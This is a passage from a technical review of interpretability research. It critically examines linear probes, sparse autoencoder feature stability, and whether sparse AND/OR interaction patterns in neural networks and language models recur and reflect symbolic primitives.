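A probe may also read information that the network does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' vectors, but changing those vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing the vectors affected the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the features closest to the direction of a probe that detects true and false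 statements were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

Information that a probe can read may also make up only a tiny part of a vector. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses probing by trying to reconstruct a network's vectors from known properties of the input. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, probes could read speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

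### Sparse autoencoders and the search for atomic features

Linear probes find only the concepts that a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find a network's features without labels, by undoing superposition. It is a small network that turns an activation vector x into a long list of strengths f and then rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

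ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry in f is a latent, or learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty for using many features at once. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input.

If sparse autoencoders worked perfectly, they would provide much of what the symbolic view requires, a list of units that are sparse, recur across inputs and combine by addition, though with graded strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these units are canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

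The size of an SAE affects which features it learns. Earlier researchers had seen features split in larger SAEs. For example, a feature for base64 text became three features, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 with 768 and 1,536 features. The larger one had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding unmatched features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so its original set of features was incomplete.

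Larger SAEs also merge features. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features and represent a blue square with two of them, while a larger one can learn all nine combinations and represent it with one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

To see whether real features were compounds of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first. The second SAE broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany, famous people and words starting with a capital E. But it explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a good deal of the Einstein feature may not be reducible to such parts.

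### Do the same features come back?

Retraining an SAE from a different random start is a simple test of whether its features recur. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Other settings give very different figures. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when the SAE kept 64 active features per input, 56% when it kept 128 and almost none when it kept 256.

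Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappeared. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many stable features returned nearly every time and a smaller group of unstable ones almost never did. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features responded more often to surface details such as fragments of words.

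Although the unstable features differed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this might happen because many different sets of features can describe a concept equally well if it lies on a curved surface. On the circle of months, one SAE might learn directions for January, May and September, and another might learn March, July and November. Either set can rebuild every point on the circle by adding positive amounts of its directions. But each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Gerasimov and colleagues' test would find no matches.

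One would therefore expect unstable features if the underlying concept were continuous, but they don't prove that it is, because SAEs can also miss features that are definitely there. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real models, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the list, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance.

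Sensible-looking features are weak evidence too. On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values or kept close to a random start. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. The comparison is a little weaker than it sounds because one restricted version only had to keep each direction's cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or more, which allows a learned component up to three quarters as large as the random one.

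Average scores may also overstate the quality of SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of total activation were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another.

### What the distributed view concedes and what it denies

Defenders of distributed coding can accept that networks can behave as if they followed rules. According to Boleda, Rumelhart and McClelland argued in 1986 that networks can support symbol-like processing. Boleda also lists parts of language that are plainly discrete. English verbs take a past tense, but prepositions don't. Two people called Elizabeth Blackburn, one a Nobel laureate and the other a judge, are different people however similar their descriptions. On the distributed view, a continuous system trained on such data will learn something close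 to a switch where a switch is useful. Because the view predicts a few switch-like features, it is hard to refute with single examples. A network in which most features were switch-like would be stronger evidence against it.

On this view, there need not be one correct list of features. A circle has no natural set of axes, and doubling the number of features in an SAE may give an equally good but finer description. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task, which is sensible if the SAE is a measuring tool but would be strange if its features were a fixed set of basic symbols.

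The distributed view has to concede more on word order because, as Zhang and McCoy point out, a plain sum of concepts doesn't record which concept fills which role (the binding problem). A defender can reply that "cats as subject" has its own direction. This reply accepts that networks encode structure, but denies that they need a reusable operation to bind items to positions. Directions alone can't settle whether networks use such an operation, because a binding scheme could also produce them. Lee and colleagues, for example, recovered the separate directions for Othello's squares from one shared set of square and state vectors.

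## Are a few interactions enough, and do they recur?

Since exact matching can't show that interactions are primitives, the case for them has to rest on other evidence. To find out whether the effects were more than a mathematical transformation of the output, Li and Zhang proposed four requirements in 2023 that real primitives should meet:

- Sparsity: a small number of interactions accounts for the score on any one input.
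- Transfer across inputs: the same interactions turn up in other inputs of the same category.
- Transfer across networks: other networks trained for the same task have them too.
- Consistent direction: an interaction nearly always raises the score for a category, or nearly always lowers it.

These requirements cover sparsity and recurrence, but not whether a pattern can form new combinations or whether it corresponds to anything inside the network.

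Li and Zhang tested small networks on six tasks: judging finished games of tic-tac-toe, working out an indoor location from wifi signals, and recognising handwritten 3s, faces with glasses, birds and 3D shapes. Every network was more than 95% accurate, so the results only cover networks that had learned their tasks well.

### How many patterns one input needs

Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, using their usual threshold of 5% of the largest effect. Whether that is few depends on the number of variables. The images and 3D shapes had eight to ten labelled parts, which form between 256 and 1,024 sets, so 80 interactions would be about 8% of the sets with ten parts and 31% with eight.

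Zhang and colleagues made the same measurement on a larger scale in 2026. They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and a 3D shape classifier on 100 motorbikes. For images and text, ten variables gave 1,024 possible AND effects and 1,024 possible OR effects. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and stayed fairly stable as models got larger. The threshold was the 2% tolerance from their fitting procedure, which differed from the threshold used in 2023.

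A short list of large effects could still miss a lot if the small effects added up. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used only the 100 strongest effects for each input, plus a constant, to predict the network's score for every masked version of that input. The average R² was 0.997, so the squared errors were 0.3% of the squared variation in the scores. The typical error was therefore about 5.5% of the scores' standard deviation (√0.003 ≈ 0.055).

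This is a close fit, but R² doesn't measure how much of the fit depends on combinations of variables. A network that added up ten independent clues would need only ten effects and would still have an R² of 1. The fitting procedure also looks for a short list of effects, so some of the sparsity may come from the method.

### The same patterns in other inputs

To test transfer across inputs, Li and Zhang built a dictionary for each category from the salient interactions that appeared most often across its inputs. They then measured the proportion of each input's salient interactions that were in the dictionary and averaged it over all the inputs. If a face has 20 salient interactions and the dictionary contains 15 of them, the coverage for that face is 75%.

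The test only makes sense if the variables correspond from one input to the next. The researchers therefore marked the same nine parts of each face in 50 photographs of people with glasses: the forehead, each eye, the nose, each cheek, the mouth, the chin and the hair. An interaction between the left eye and the nose in one photograph can count as the same pattern in another.

Li and Zhang found that dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions covered about 60–80% of the salient ones when they raised the threshold for salience from the usual 5% of the largest effect to 10%. At 5%, similar coverage required dictionaries of 40 to 150 interactions. In the 2026 study, a dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions for faces with glasses and 68.7% for motorbikes.

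Nine parts form 512 sets, so there are 1,024 possible AND and OR interactions. A dictionary of 100 chosen at random would cover about 10%. This baseline is slightly too low, because the researchers chose the most frequent interactions from the same inputs they used to measure coverage. If each of 50 faces had 50 salient interactions scattered at random among the 1,024, the 100 most frequent would cover about 22% of the salient interactions, because some would recur by chance. The observed figures are far above both baselines.

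A more serious concern is that salient interactions tend to be of low order. Nine parts make only nine single variables and 36 pairs, so a dictionary of 100 can include all of them in both AND and OR form. If most salient interactions were singles and pairs, someone could write a dictionary with high coverage without looking at the network. A fairer baseline would be a random dictionary with the same mix of orders. One of Li and Zhang's tasks also made transfer easy, because the tic-tac-toe positions they compared all had an X in every square of the middle row. It would be surprising if the network's patterns for these positions had little in common.

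Ordinary text has no equivalent of the labelled parts, since the third word of one sentence may have nothing to do with the third word of another. The dictionary results therefore concern inputs with a fixed layout, such as faces and motorbikes. For language, the evidence comes from giving the same words to different models or changing the text around them.

### The same patterns in other networks

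Li and Zhang also compared pairs of networks trained for the same task. For a given input, they measured the proportion of the first network's salient interactions that were also salient in the second. They kept the second network's salience threshold at 5% of its largest effect and raised the first network's in steps from 5% to 30%. The table gives the results for two pairs of networks that recognised handwritten 3s.

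| Threshold in the first network | Two VGG-13 networks | Two VGG-16 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the largest effect | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 15% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Across the tasks, the overlap ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95, compared with usually below 0.05 for random sets of interactions of the same size. Chance alone would produce roughly that lower figure, because if the second network has 50 salient interactions among 1,024 sets, a random set has about a 5% chance of being one of them.

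The strongest interactions of one network therefore nearly always appear in the other, but many of the weaker ones do not. When the same threshold is applied to both networks, about four in ten of one network's interactions are missing from the other, even though both have the same design and are almost perfect at a simple task.

Some of the differences may come from the fitting, since Chen and colleagues got different lists when they fitted the same BERT model twice. For AND interactions in the smaller of their two BERT models, the lists overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the roughly 10% expected from two random lists of 100 out of 1,024. The strongest interactions could still be stable, because a list of 100 includes many weak ones, but a pattern missing from a second network's list could still be present in that network.

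Chen and colleagues' joint fitting favours shared patterns, so the opposite error, overstating the overlap between networks, is also possible. In one example, two BERT models given the same sentence shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions under joint fitting and 16 under separate fitting, so the extra nine came from the fitting method alone.

### A consistent direction

Li and Zhang measured how consistently an interaction pushed a category's score in one direction. Among the inputs where the interaction was salient, they counted how often it raised the score and how often it lowered it, then divided the larger count by the total. The result lies between 0.5 and 1. An interaction that raises the score for 36 faces and lowers it for 4 gets 36/40 = 0.9. For motorbikes, the combination of the light, the front wheel and the middle of the frame raised the score in all five examples they show,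 while the combination of the handle, the front wheel and the front of the frame usually lowered it.

The average, weighted by how often each interaction was salient, was usually above 0.8. An interaction salient in only one input automatically scores 1, and one salient in five inputs with directions decided by coin flips would average 0.69. Weighting by frequency reduces this upward bias but doesn't remove it. An average of 0.8 also allows one occurrence in five to go against the interaction's usual direction, whereas a symbol whose contribution was the same in every context would score close to 1.

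### When the patterns fail to recur

Li and Zhang also looked for networks that would fail their tests, and describe three cases.

In the first experiment, they gave random labels to some of the training examples in the wifi task. A network can only memorise such examples, because their labels follow no pattern. As the proportion of random labels grew, dictionaries of a given size covered fewer of the salient interactions, and the direction of the effects became less consistent.

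They then added random noise to the wifi signals without changing the labels. Coverage and consistency fell again. Li and Zhang suggest that a network may treat any task that is too difficult for it much like noise.

In the remaining case, Li and Zhang added a shortcut to the task of telling pictures of birds from pictures of background. They coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red, so colour alone gave the answer. The networks trained on these pictures were 100% accurate, but combinations of image parts now contributed only a small share of the total effect.

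The formula still reproduced the scores in all three cases, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that interactions will recur or that combinations will matter. This partly answers the original worry. But the two noise experiments used one small type of network on one task, and they distinguish regular behaviour from memorisation. A network with smooth, graded knowledge would also respond similarly to similar inputs, so its interactions would recur too. Li and Zhang concluded that it was still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network.

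The coloured birds also show that a network could pass the other tests without combining anything. A few patches that each indicate blue would produce only a few effects, which could recur from picture to picture and always push the output in the same direction.

### Simple patterns generalise best

An interaction of order 1 is the effect of a single variable, and even a model that only added up its inputs would have such effects. The claim that networks use symbolic combinations therefore depends on interactions of order 2 and above.

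Zhang and colleagues measured how well interactions of different orders generalise by splitting a set of training images in half and training one VGG-16 image classifier on each half. They counted an interaction in one network as generalisable if it was also salient, with the same sign, in the other. More than 70% of the total effect of first-order interactions was generalisable, compared with 32.75% at order 6. Overall, less than half of the effect was generalisable (42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect).

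The best results are thus for effects that involve no combination of variables. The decline with order has several possible causes. Ten variables form ten sets of order 1 but 210 sets of order 6, so two networks can differ in many more ways at the higher order. A sixth-order effect also has about 5.7 times as much noise as a first-order one. Training two networks on the same half of the images would show how much they differ for reasons other than their data.

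"Generalisable" also has a narrow meaning in this experiment. Both halves came from the same collection of images, so if cows always stood on grass in that collection, both networks could learn to use grass as evidence for a cow. The pattern would count as generalisable but would fail for a cow on a beach.

Other evidence suggests that high-order interactions are less stable. In an appendix, Li and Zhang altered images of digits by up to a quarter of the pixel range, choosing the changes to mislead the network. They measured how much the interactions' effects changed relative to their original strength, and found values of 0.81 at order 1, 2.45 at order 3 and 14.89 at order 6.

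High-order interactions aren't always errors, though. Chen and colleagues' own example of a primitive is the idiom "raining cats and dogs", which needs all four words. A network with only single-word and pairwise interactions could not represent it as a unit.

### How the patterns change during training

Zhang and colleagues also followed a VGG-16 network through 256 epochs (passes through its training data), measured its interactions on 200 images it had not trained on, and found two phases.

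At first, middle- and high-order interactions weakened while low-order ones strengthened. After eight epochs, most of the effect came from single variables and pairs. Later, the network began to overfit, improving on its training images by learning details that don't hold for new ones. As it did, middle- and high-order interactions strengthened again.

This agrees with the finding that simple interactions generalise better, and it suggests that much of what the network adds late in training is specific to its training images. But the evidence is only that the two changes happened together. To test whether the high-order interactions cause the overfitting, researchers could suppress them late in training and check whether it stops. The strengths are also relative, because the researchers rescaled them at each stage to allow for growth in the network's outputs. An interaction type can therefore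 gain relative strength while its absolute effect stays the same.

### Different language models, the same prompt

For language models, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt and explained the score of a next token that both ranked first. An interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. Sharing was highest for single words and pairs, and interactions of orders 8 to 10 were too rare to support a conclusion. The researchers used the joint extraction method of Chen and colleagues, which favours shared interactions, so some of the measured sharing is due to the method.

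Lou and colleagues made a broader comparison in June 2026. Their models ranged from BERT-large to Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, and their prompts came from financial texts and Wikipedia. They used ten words from each prompt as variables. The algorithm they give fits each model separately and does not reward interactions shared across models.

Only 2 to 22 interactions per prompt were shared, compared with 58 to 78 that were not. These ranges suggest that each model's list had about 80 interactions, of which 3% to 28% were shared. Two random lists of 80 from about 2,000 candidates would have about three interactions in common, about half of them with the same sign. The number shared therefore ranged from roughly chance level to about 14 times that level.

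The picture looks quite different when Lou and colleagues measure effects instead of counting interactions. Between the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61–77% of the score. The main reason is that positive and negative effects cancel much more among the interactions that are not shared. Suppose the shared interactions add 3 to a score, and the others add 5 and subtract 4:

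| | Shared | Not shared | Proportion shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net effect | 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3/4 = 75% |
| Total absolute effect | 3 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3/12 = 25% |

Lou and colleagues conclude from the net effect that the interactions specific to one model behave like noise. That is reasonable for the full prompt, but hiding a word can remove the cancellation. If all the positive effects in the "not shared" column depended on one word, hiding that word would leave −4 and change the score a great deal. So the interactions that cancel on the full prompt may still be needed to match the masked scores, and that match is the main evidence that a list of interactions is faithful to the model.

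Older models such as BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B had less in common with the rest. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that language models converge on the same patterns as they improve. However, BERT and RoBERTa are not entirely comparable with the others, because they were trained to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text. Some of the advanced models are also related, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B was built from a Llama model, but the researchers found high similarity across model families too. They used only 20 prompts from each source and describe their results as preliminary.

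### Small changes to the prompt

If interactions are stable units of inference, they should also stay the same under changes that don't affect the meaning of a question. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, with multiple-choice questions and 50 open-weight language models. They varied only the template around the question and options, for example by writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". The words in the question and options were the variables, so they could compare the lists of interactions from different templates item by item.

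One question was which of several animals does not lay eggs. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed with the template, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which comes much closer to expressing the answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

This kind of instability was common. When a change of template altered the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions changed sign, and only 2.7–6.8% kept their sign and stayed between half and double their original size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions were unstable (60–80% in the individual cases that Qin and colleagues examined).

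They also gave each model a sensitivity score from 0 to 2, where 0 means no change and any interaction that changes sign counts as 2. The scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. If no interaction had changed sign, a score of 1.27 would correspond to every effect growing or shrinking by a factor of about 4.5.

Low-order interactions were again the most stable. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. All three factors stabilised low-order interactions but had little effect on high-order ones.

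These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model answers a question by applying a fixed set of patterns to its words. A supporter of that idea could reply that the template is part of the input, so a new template may change how the same words work together. The measure also exaggerates the instability of interactions near the threshold, because a drop from just above the threshold to almost nothing counts as a very large relative change. The researchers fitted each prompt separately, so some of the changes may come from the ambiguity that Chen and colleagues found. Fitting the same prompt several times would show how many.

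## Why interactions should be sparse, and when they are not

Measurements can show that particular models have few salient interactions, but not why, or whether other models will also have few. Ren and colleagues presented a theorem at ICLR 2024 that attempts to explain this sparsity. The proof uses only the model's scores on masked samples, mostly averages of them, and makes no reference to layers, weights or attention heads.

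### Conditions on the masked scores

Let n be the number of input variables, and let ū(m) be the average rise in the score, compared with the fully masked input, over all masked samples with exactly m visible variables. The theorem assumes:

- An order limit: interactions among more than M variables have no effect, where M is less than n.
- Monotonicity: ū(m) never falls as m increases.
- Gradual decline: hiding variables doesn't destroy the score too quickly. For any m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m), where p is a positive constant.

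The argument for the order limit is that an AND pattern of 100 variables would vanish if any one of them were hidden, and Ren and colleagues regard such a fragile pattern as overfitting. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives some support. It proves that random disturbances affect high-order interactions more, which makes them harder to learn for networks whose weights are probability distributions. This support is indirect because ordinary networks have fixed weights.

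Monotonicity concerns averages, so a particular word can still lower the score. Ren and colleagues illustrate monotonicity with the function x1·x2·x3 + x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x2 + x3. The function has five inputs, each 0 or 1, and two of them do not affect its output.

| Visible variables | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5 |

(Their paper gives 1.8 for three visible variables, because it counts one of the ten subsets as 0 instead of 1.)

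The constant p sets how fast the score may fall as variables are hidden. If p is 1, hiding half the variables leaves at least 50% of the rise on average. That minimum drops to 35% if p is 1.5 and to 0.1% if p is 10. The smallest p that fits the table is 2.

The value of p also reflects how much the output depends on combinations. Two independent clues with effects of 0.8 and 0.7 give p = 1, because the average output is then proportional to the number of visible variables. In the "green hand" example, with effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 1.2, the average output is 0.15 with one word visible and 1.5 with both, so p must be at least 3.3. If neither word had an effect alone, ū(1) would be zero and no value of p would be large enough. Yet a network whose only pattern was one such pair would be extremely sparse. The conditions are therefore sufficient for the theorem but not necessary for sparsity, and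 networks in which single variables account for much of the output satisfy them most easily.

### From averages to order totals

Let A(k) be the sum of the effects of all interactions of order k. In the example, A(1) is 2, A(2) is 2 and A(3) is 1. An interaction among k variables contributes to a masked sample only if all k are visible. When m of the n variables are visible, this is true for a fraction (m choose k)/(n choose k) of the samples. So

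ū(m) = Σ [(m choose k)/(n choose k)] · A(k), summed over the orders k.

For three visible variables, this gives (3/5) × 2 + (3/10) × 2 + (1/10) × 1 = 1.9, as in the table.

The equations also work in reverse, so the averages determine the order totals. The example's curve rises by 0.4 on its first step and 0.6 on its second. Multiplying the difference of 0.2 by the ten possible pairs gives A(2) = 2. If the curve were a straight line, every total above order 1 would be zero. These higher-order totals thus measure how much the curve bends, scaled by the number of possible sets. Ten variables form 252 sets of order 5, so even a small irregularity in the curve can produce a large fifth-order total.

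The conditions limit these irregularities. Monotonicity keeps ū(m) from going below zero, and gradual decline keeps it below m^p · ū(1). Ren and colleagues derive from these bounds that each order total is at most roughly n^(p+δ) · ū(1). Without δ, the factor for ten variables would be 10 if p is 1 and about 32 if p is 1.5. But δ depends on how much the totals of different orders cancel each other, and it can be large.

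### From totals to a number of patterns

An order total can be small because there are few effects or because large positive and negative effects cancel. The cancellation ratio η distinguishes these cases by dividing the absolute value of the order total by the sum of the absolute effects. For example, effects of 3, 2 and −1 add up to 4, their absolute values add up to 6, and η is 2/3.

If an interaction counts as salient when its absolute effect is at least τ, then the number of salient interactions of order k is at most

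|A(k)| / (τ · η).

The sum of the absolute effects is the total divided by η, and each salient interaction contributes at least the threshold τ to that sum. If the total is 4, η is 2/3 and τ is 0.5, the sum is 6, so there can be at most 12 salient interactions. Halving either τ or η doubles the bound.

Much of the argument depends on η. Suppose a network with ten variables has no fifth-order effects. If we then give half of the 252 fifth-order sets an effect of 1 and the other half an effect of −1, every average stays the same, so monotonicity and gradual decline still hold, but the network has 252 more interactions. Only the value of η rules out this case. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that near-complete cancellation makes the bound much higher, but they argue that the bound remains far below the number of possible sets unless η is exponentially small.

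They also point out that monotonicity and gradual decline take little compute to check, because a researcher can estimate the averages from a sample of masked inputs. But η depends on the individual effects, so checking the averages alone can't predict that a network will be sparse.

### Checks on three language models

Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on text from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. They used ten words from each sentence as variables, which gives 1,024 possible AND interactions, and counted an interaction as salient if its effect was at least 5% of the largest.

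| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that met the monotonicity condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average salient interactions in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average salient interactions in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The bounds are about six to seven times the real counts, but they still exclude more than 70% of the possible interactions. At a threshold of 10%, a small network trained on tabular data about television news had an average count of 54 and a bound of 229.

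With measured values of A(k) and η, the formula reduces to the sum of the absolute effects divided by the threshold. The number of effects above the threshold can never exceed this value, so the gap between counts and bounds is not a successful prediction. The bounds do indicate that the absolute effects were small in total, at roughly 9 to 15 times the largest single effect if the researchers evaluated the formula in this way.

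The sentences that broke the monotonicity condition had a larger number of salient interactions, but still only 4–8% of those possible. Something other than the theorem must explain this sparsity. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models were not trained enough for such varied text. That might explain why the averages were not monotonic, but not why so few interactions were salient.

The measured values of p were around 0.9 to 1.5. They easily satisfy the gradual decline condition, but they are also close to 1, the value for a model that only adds up independent clues. The evidence that best fits the theorem therefore does little to show whether the models combine their inputs.

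In these tests, the researchers set the order limit M to 9, which excludes only the interaction among all ten words. They found that high-order effects were usually close to zero, but only after applying a noise-removal procedure that could shift each score by up to 4% of the gap between the scores for the full and fully masked inputs. A fifth-order effect combines 32 scores, so these shifts could in principle change it by up to 128% of that gap. The procedure may therefore have produced some of the near-zero effects.

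The choice of sentences also favoured the theorem. The researchers discarded sentences where the model predicted a word such as "the", or where revealing the ten words raised the log odds by less than a threshold, which ranged from 1 to 3 depending on the model. Monotonicity probably fails most often when a prediction depends little on the visible words, so the percentages in the table may be too high for ordinary text.

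### The criteria of 2026

The 2024 conditions were still in use in mid-2026. Zhang and colleagues restated them in their study of fine-tuning, as did Lou and colleagues in their comparison of language models, and both groups then measured sparsity directly. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced the conditions with two less restrictive criteria in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*.

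Monotonicity is one of them. The other, C-smoothness, limits how sharply the curve of averages can bend. If v̄(k) is the average score with k visible variables, scaled to 0 for the fully masked input and at most 1 for the whole input, then

|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n.

With ten variables and C = 1, the average gain from revealing one more variable can differ from the previous gain by at most 0.1. These criteria don't limit the order of interactions or use a constant p. No value of p allows a network that responds only to a complete pair, but such a network can meet these criteria as long as the average is allowed to stay level at first.

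The new analysis also includes OR interactions, and its upper bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = M/(η · ε).

Here ε is both the permitted error in matching each masked score and the threshold for salience, and η is a single cancellation ratio for all orders and both types. M, which previously meant the highest order, is now the smallest sum of absolute order totals, across AND and OR interactions together, that can reproduce the curve of averages to within ε. The bound therefore applies to a set of interactions whose totals reach that minimum.

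Suppose the averages rise linearly from 0 to 1, so M is about 1, and ε is 0.02. With the mean η of 0.376 that Zhang and colleagues measured for language models, the bound is about 133 interactions out of 2,048. With their mean of 0.247 for image classifiers, it is about 202, and with an η of 0.1 it would be 500.

Zhang and colleagues derived the formula mathematically but measured η in trained networks, where it was above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of inputs to image classifiers. To see how large M tends to be, they drew 10,000 random curves that met both criteria for each setting of n, C and ε. The 95th percentile of M was small compared with the number of possible interactions.

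The sampling shows that most curves of this kind have a small M, but it doesn't prove that all of them do, and trained networks may not be spread evenly over the possible curves. However, Zhang and colleagues report that most inputs to their models met the criteria, including inputs to image classifiers with 13 variables.

Another difficulty is that sparsity itself can increase the measured η, because a few effects tend to cancel less completely than many. Eight effects of the same order, with equal size and random signs, have an average η of 0.27, while 252 such effects average only 0.05. A high η may therefore be partly a result of the sparsity it is supposed to help explain.

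### Cases where sparsity fails

Ren and colleagues describe several kinds of network output that don't produce a short list of interactions. The least interesting is random noise in the scores, which they consider removable.

High-order OR patterns are more revealing. A network might recognise the sky if any one of many blue patches is visible, and describing this pattern takes an enormous number of AND terms. Ren and colleagues propose treating the whole OR as one concept and removing it, after which the remaining output would probably be sparse. This case need not violate the order limit, although they say it does.

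Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of nine variables is visible, and a tenth variable does nothing. With M = 9, as in their experiments, the order limit holds. The average output is 0.9 with one visible variable and 1 with more, so it is monotonic and meets the gradual decline condition even with p = 0.2. All the effects within an order have the same sign, so η is 1. Yet all 511 non-empty subsets of the nine variables have an AND effect of 1 or −1. The theorem still holds, because δ rises to about 2 and makes the bound large. But all three conditions can be met, with no cancellation within an order, while about half of the possible interactions are equally strong.

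A single OR term describes the same network. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) extends the sparsity proof to OR patterns by swapping masked and unmasked variables. The conditions must then also hold for the swapped scores. For gradual decline, hiding the first few variables must already lower the score noticeably. The checks on the three language models tested only the original condition.

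Periodic functions are another exception. Ren and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the sine of the sum of the visible inputs. If each of ten variables adds 90 degrees, the output stays between −1 and 1, but the interaction among all ten has an effect of −32. If each adds only 9 degrees, the output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and only the ten single-variable effects pass the 5% threshold. So a periodic function is a problem only if it bends sharply over the range of masked inputs.

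The smooth version also shows that limiting the number of salient effects doesn't by itself limit the total of the small ones. Its ten salient effects are each 0.156, so they alone would give an output of 1.56 for the whole input, when the true output is 1. The difference comes from hundreds of small effects, including one of about −0.004 for every pair. Any smoothly curved function can have many effects that are tiny but not zero, although Ren and colleagues think this is unrealistic for a network, since each effect is a sum of so many scores.

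Interactions can also fail to be sparse if the task depends on every input. When Ren and colleagues trained a network to judge whether a binary sequence contained an odd number of 1s, p was between 9.9 and 19.7, far too large for the theorem to give a useful bound.

### A property of the task or of the network

Ren and colleagues conclude that sparse interactions come from "the property of the task", not from a network's architecture or sparsity in its weights or internal features. In their view, a task that requires smooth inference on partly hidden inputs leads any well-trained network to sparse interactions. Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the same position and add that similar symbolic patterns may emerge in other black-box systems. They also suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons, on the grounds that interactions transfer better between inputs and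 between models.

The tasks don't obviously require networks to respond smoothly to masking. People often have to recognise partly hidden objects, so it is reasonable to expect an image classifier to cope with missing patches. But language models normally learn from complete text, not text with ten words replaced by baseline vectors. The researchers measured a smooth response in these models too, but it may be due as much to how networks generalise as to the task.

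The theorem's independence from architecture also limits what it can show about a network. A table of stored scores with the same averages and the same η would get the same bound, although it performs no inference. The theorem makes sparse interactions less surprising, and therefore weaker evidence of a symbolic mechanism. A network's masked scores could satisfy the conditions whether it combines discrete parts internally or computes a smooth function with graded features.

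The theorem also does not establish that the patterns recur across inputs, because its bound applies to one input at a time. Ren and colleagues argue that they must recur, because a network that used different interactions for every input would need a very large number of them, but the bound does not rule this out. A language model with 50 salient interactions in each of 1,000 sentences could have 50,000 different patterns and still satisfy the theorem's conditions for every sentence.

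Researchers outside the group make weaker claims about sparsity. Kang treats it as an assumption supported by measurements, and adds that an arbitrary function requires computing everything. *SPEX* reports that the outputs of deep networks are also sparse and mostly low-order when described with XOR patterns, whose contribution changes sign each time one of their variables is hidden or revealed. The same network can therefore have short descriptions in both AND patterns and XOR patterns, so sparsity alone is no reason to think that either set contains the units the network uses.

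## Do interactions describe the network or only its outputs?

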